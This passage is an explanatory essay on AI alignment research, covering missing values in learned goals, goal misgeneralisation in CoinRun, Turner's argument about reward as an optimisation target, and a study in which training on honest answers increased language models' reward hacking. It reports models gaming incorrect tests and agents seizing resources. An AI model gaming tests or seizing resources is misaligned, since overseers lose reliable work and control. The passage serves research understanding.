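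| Error in the agent's values | Loss if the ten values add up | Loss if each one is essential |
|---|---|---|
| One value gets half its proper weight | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| One value is missing | 5.1% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's conclusion corresponds to the bottom right cell. He assumes that the missing value is essential and that the agent controls enough of the world to leave none of that value in it.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) answers that approximately correct values may be good enough. The top row shows when this would be true. An agent that learned its values from people might give each of them a slightly wrong weight without dropping any. Limiting the agent's power would also reduce the loss. If it controlled only half the resources, and people spread the other half evenly over all ten values, the worst-case loss would fall from 100 per cent to about 2 per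 cent.

Both of these assumptions are open to doubt. A passage in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. In ordinary life they are very similar people, but with unlimited power, according to the passage, the first would seek bliss and the second nothingness. Negative utilitarians in effect leave happiness out, so this is another case of a missing value, which would be hard to notice from their everyday choices.

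AI Impacts also quotes Grace's remark that maximising utility quickly gives an agent an interest in controlling everything, at least for many utility functions. Such an agent wouldn't leave half the resources to people if it could take them. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers her objections, or that they don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument.

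The disagreement is about whether learned values would leave out things that matter or only weight them wrongly, and about how much control the agent would have. Accuracy in ordinary situations can't settle the first question, because hard optimisation leads an agent into unusual ones.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent trained with an exactly correct reward can still learn to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran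 past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward was correct in both the training levels and the new ones, but in the training levels a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have had the same values. The agent therefore couldn't tell from experience which was the goal, and running to the right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

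When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. An agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 10 points in one level out of 50, or 0.2 points per level on average, so even a small difference in reward can have a large effect on what an agent learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

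One can object that these experiments reveal a fault in the training levels, not in the idea of training on a correct reward, and that the fault is cheap to fix. Nor did the agent ignore the coin completely. It missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it at all. But to fix the fault, a designer has to know what to vary, and other tests by Langosco and colleagues suggest that this can be difficult:

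- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner, the agent went on using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training contained nothing to show whether colour or shape mattered.
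- An agent received rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and fetching them delayed its reward.

A better learning method may also help without any change to the reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward information there, and reports that it learned to pursue the coin.

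### What a reward does to a network

All the calculations of regret assumed that training produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes this for policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest of them, called REINFORCE, one action changes the network by

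step size × return × the direction that makes the action more likely.

The return determines only the size and sign of the change. The formula does not give the network the aim of getting reward. Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to the rubbish when the reward comes, so training strengthens whatever made it notice the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never rewarded it for thinking about the button.

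An infinite reward in such a system would require an infinitely large change to the network. No computer could make that change, so the agent wouldn't learn that the outcome is infinitely good.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He accepts that training selects for agents that get high reward. But if reward always comes with rubbish being put in bins, training selects just as strongly for agents that want rubbish in bins. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who mostly want other things.

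Some methods are proven to find the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for instance, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and passes the value of a distant reward back, step by step, to the states that lead to it. Turner replies that these proofs require conditions that never hold in the real world, such as the agent trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy it.

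In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once an agent understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever brings reward tends to outperform a policy of completing the task, so training should select it over time. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion agreed perfectly in practice, which he calls "an extremely strong condition". Suppose a human grader wrongly passes bad work in 2 cases out of 100. An agent that can tell which cases these are and aims for the grade has a small advantage over one that aims for good work. In CoinRun, a difference in 2 per cent of levels was enough to change what the agent pursued, though a grader's mistakes may be harder to learn than the position of a coin.

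Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replies that rewards may match the task closely early on, when the agent acquires its aims. If the agent comes to care about the task and understands its own situation, it might then avoid experiences that would teach it to care about reward instead.

Turner limits his argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He also says he hasn't analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would affect this argument. Pretraining may have included text about rewards, so the model could already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

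The answer affects how much a reward error matters. If Christiano is right, a capable agent will look for every difference between the reward and the task, including those it never encountered in training. If Turner is right, an error that the agent never encounters in training may do no harm, even though exploiting it would have earned more reward.

### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

Hacking can also increase when every label is right. Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, demonstrated this with programming problems in which one of the tests was incorrect (TurnTrout is Turner's username). A model could hack a problem by adding code just to pass the incorrect test. The experiment had three stages:

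- GPT-4o-mini solved the problems with a prompt that encouraged hacking, writing ten answers to each.
- The researchers kept only honest answers. They used a language model to detect hacks and then searched by hand, which turned up two or three more. This left 146 examples.
- They trained models on these examples with the encouraging prompt removed.

After this training, GPT-4o hacked more often than before, although every training example ended in an honest answer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked frequently before, hacked less often. But every model hacked more than it did when trained on examples that kept their original prompt.

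The likely explanation is in the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the examples mentioned a test, 32 per cent stated that they intended to pass the tests, and 20 per cent noted that one of the tests was incorrect. The labels were based only on the final answer, so training also strengthened the habit of thinking about the tests. In the comments on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Turner takes this as support for his view that rewards strengthen the reasoning that leads to them. One could also conclude that the labels were too narrow, and that a judge who read the reasoning would have rejected some of the examples.

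Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned by imitating selected examples, not by collecting rewards for their own attempts. The examples also came from a prompt that encouraged hacking and was removed before training, which engineers don't normally do. One commenter suspected that selecting honest answers had favoured problems where hacking was unnatural, although taking the best of ten answers reduces that effect. Another suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and expected most of the increase to vanish. If the increase remained, the written reasoning could not be its main cause.
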